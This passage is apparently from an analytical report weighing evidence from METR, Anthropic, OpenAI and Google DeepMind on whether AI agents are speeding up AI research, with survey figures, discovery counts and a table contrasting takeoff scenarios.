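All four values for overall progress lie within METR's range of 1.3 to 3, so a company with the same 12-fold gain might still be able to go many times faster, or it might have almost reached its limit.

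A survey at OpenAI suggests a smaller gain per researcher. It asked researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of the team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If 60% of a team with agents is worth as much as the whole team without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. A 12-fold gain would justify giving up 92% of the team. People may be reluctant to trade away colleagues in a survey, and Anthropic's unreleased models may be better. But people think harder about what they would sacrifice than about an emoji poll, and the gap between 1.7 and 12 is very large.

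Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, bases another estimate on the amount of code written. Anthropic reports that its staff add eight times as much code per day as they did before 2025. If other work had taken up half of their time, and each piece of code still needed as much of that work, the amount of code could at most have doubled. It rose eightfold, so other work must limit coding less than that. Kwa concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic gets done. This assumes that a line of code is as useful as before and that the code is no wordier. Others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

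### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration of its AI research as a whole and rated the risk from such acceleration as low for now. The finding rests on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists, according to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), a Russian news article. AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but people still had to contribute to about 88% of code changes. They also chose the research directions, designed the experiments and worked out what had gone wrong in training. The share of changes they handed entirely to an agent rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September.

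Google DeepMind tracks its progress with an index of 92 benchmarks. Since April 2026 the index has risen by 0.118 points a month, up from 0.091, or about 1.3 times as fast. The difference is not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance, but a real acceleration can't be ruled out. METR gave two figures for acceleration at Anthropic that it would not have found surprising, and the lower was also 1.3. The two companies' results are therefore closer than "no significant acceleration" and "twice as fast" suggest, though their indexes are not directly comparable. Google DeepMind's new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power.

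Six weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, gave AI much more of the credit. He told the Financial Times that advances in recursive self-improvement had sped up Gemini's development and improved its performance, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*. Google had released newer models by then, so the situation may have changed. But he gave no measurements, and an executive describing his company's recovery has reasons to emphasise such progress. The October report is the better evidence, even though it involved only 12 people.

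OpenAI's figures suggest that its agents help more with some research tasks than others. The agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. On research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. Staff effort on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September, more than in any other major research area, partly because researchers moved from other work. This is some evidence that OpenAI is putting more people on safety, but hours worked can't be used to judge whether its reviews have become faster.

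Anthropic reports that Claude leads 26% of its model research. By Amdahl's law, if Claude did that share instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. Most of a doubling in research speed would therefore have to come from AI helping with work that people still lead. Anthropic's staff likewise told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people.

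### Discoveries that anyone can count

Public records avoid the problem of redacted evidence. In August, METR's *Q* (2026) compared the rate of discovery before and after January 2026 in security flaws, mathematics and software optimisation.

Reports of security flaws rose most sharply. People reported 6 in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in all of 2025, and 39 by early August 2026. For the Firefox browser, the count rose from 210 to 342. One database recorded 45% more flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more that attackers were known to have exploited. Exploitation can lag by months or years, and many of the additional flaws are minor. As with the 12-fold gain, the value of the output may not have grown as much as its volume.

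In mathematics, METR saw some acceleration but thought it was hard to measure. Monthly submissions of combinatorics papers nearly doubled between January and July, and AI helped solve three problems from well-known lists. The count of solved problems is already out of date because it doesn't include the Navier–Stokes problem, which OpenAI's agents have solved.

The third area is closest to AI research. METR tracked seven measures of software and algorithms, including the time it takes to train the small language model NanoGPT, the strength of the chess program Stockfish and the theoretical speed of matrix multiplication. None had clearly begun to improve faster by August, but matrix multiplication has since improved abruptly. Between 1990 and 2024, mathematicians lowered its best known exponent by only about 0.004. In October, OpenAI published a method that lowered it to 9/4, 0.12 below the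 2024 record.

The lack of acceleration in the other measures is puzzling because their quick, reliable evaluators suit automated search. METR suggests that people may have spent more on looking for security flaws, AI may be worse at optimisation, or laboratories may be keeping their best methods secret. OpenAI, for example, has reported that GPT-5.6 Sol made the company's models over 15% more efficient at generating text, a gain that no public record would have captured.

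Another possible reason is that agents can search for software flaws in parallel but have to improve on NanoGPT records largely in sequence. A thousand agents can look for flaws in a thousand programs, and every flaw they find counts. To set a NanoGPT record, an agent has to beat the latest version, which already includes everyone else's improvements. If AI research at the frontier is more like the NanoGPT work, extra agents will help it less. But laboratories have many parts of a model to improve at once, so frontier research is probably a mixture of the two.

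### What the two views predicted

Both views allow for AI being of some use in AI research, so a faster pace alone can't decide between them, and the size of the gain is better evidence. Under Naam's estimate of a very weak loop, AI would make research only 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive. If better methods account for half of all progress, overall progress would then be 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast. METR's central estimates imply that AI has made Anthropic's progress about 1.8 times as fast as before, well above that range. The low end of METR's range implies about 1.24 times, which is consistent with Naam's estimate. METR's assessment therefore makes a very weak loop less likely, at least at Anthropic, but doesn't rule it out.

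The acceleration is weaker evidence for an explosion. Eth and Davidson's argument is about what happens once AI does all the research, but METR found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds is disputed, and a single year of data can hardly show that it does. The table uses an invented index that rose by 10 points a year until a change in October 2025, and each row shows the total gain since then.

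| What changed | After six months | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single jump of 10 points, then the old pace | 15 | 20 | 30 |
| A lasting doubling of the pace | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| A pace that itself doubles every year | 8 | 20 | 60 |

After one year, all three rows show a gain of 20 points. Models from the months in between can help rule out the single jump, and Brinsa reports that Anthropic's unreleased models made a lasting change look more plausible than a jump. The other two rows differ by only about two points at six months, which is too small to detect when the choice of assumptions can move the measured acceleration from 1.1 to 2.9.

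A lasting doubling of the pace would fit Lambert's expectation that progress will follow a straight line, even if a steeper one than before. It would also fit the growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues describe, in which AI quickly improves the parts of research it can help with and the remaining parts then limit progress. A pace that keeps rising would support the opposing view. METR says its estimate may be too low, partly because some growth rates appear to have risen further recently. If they have, the gap between the last two rows of the table should be wide enough to measure by late 2027.
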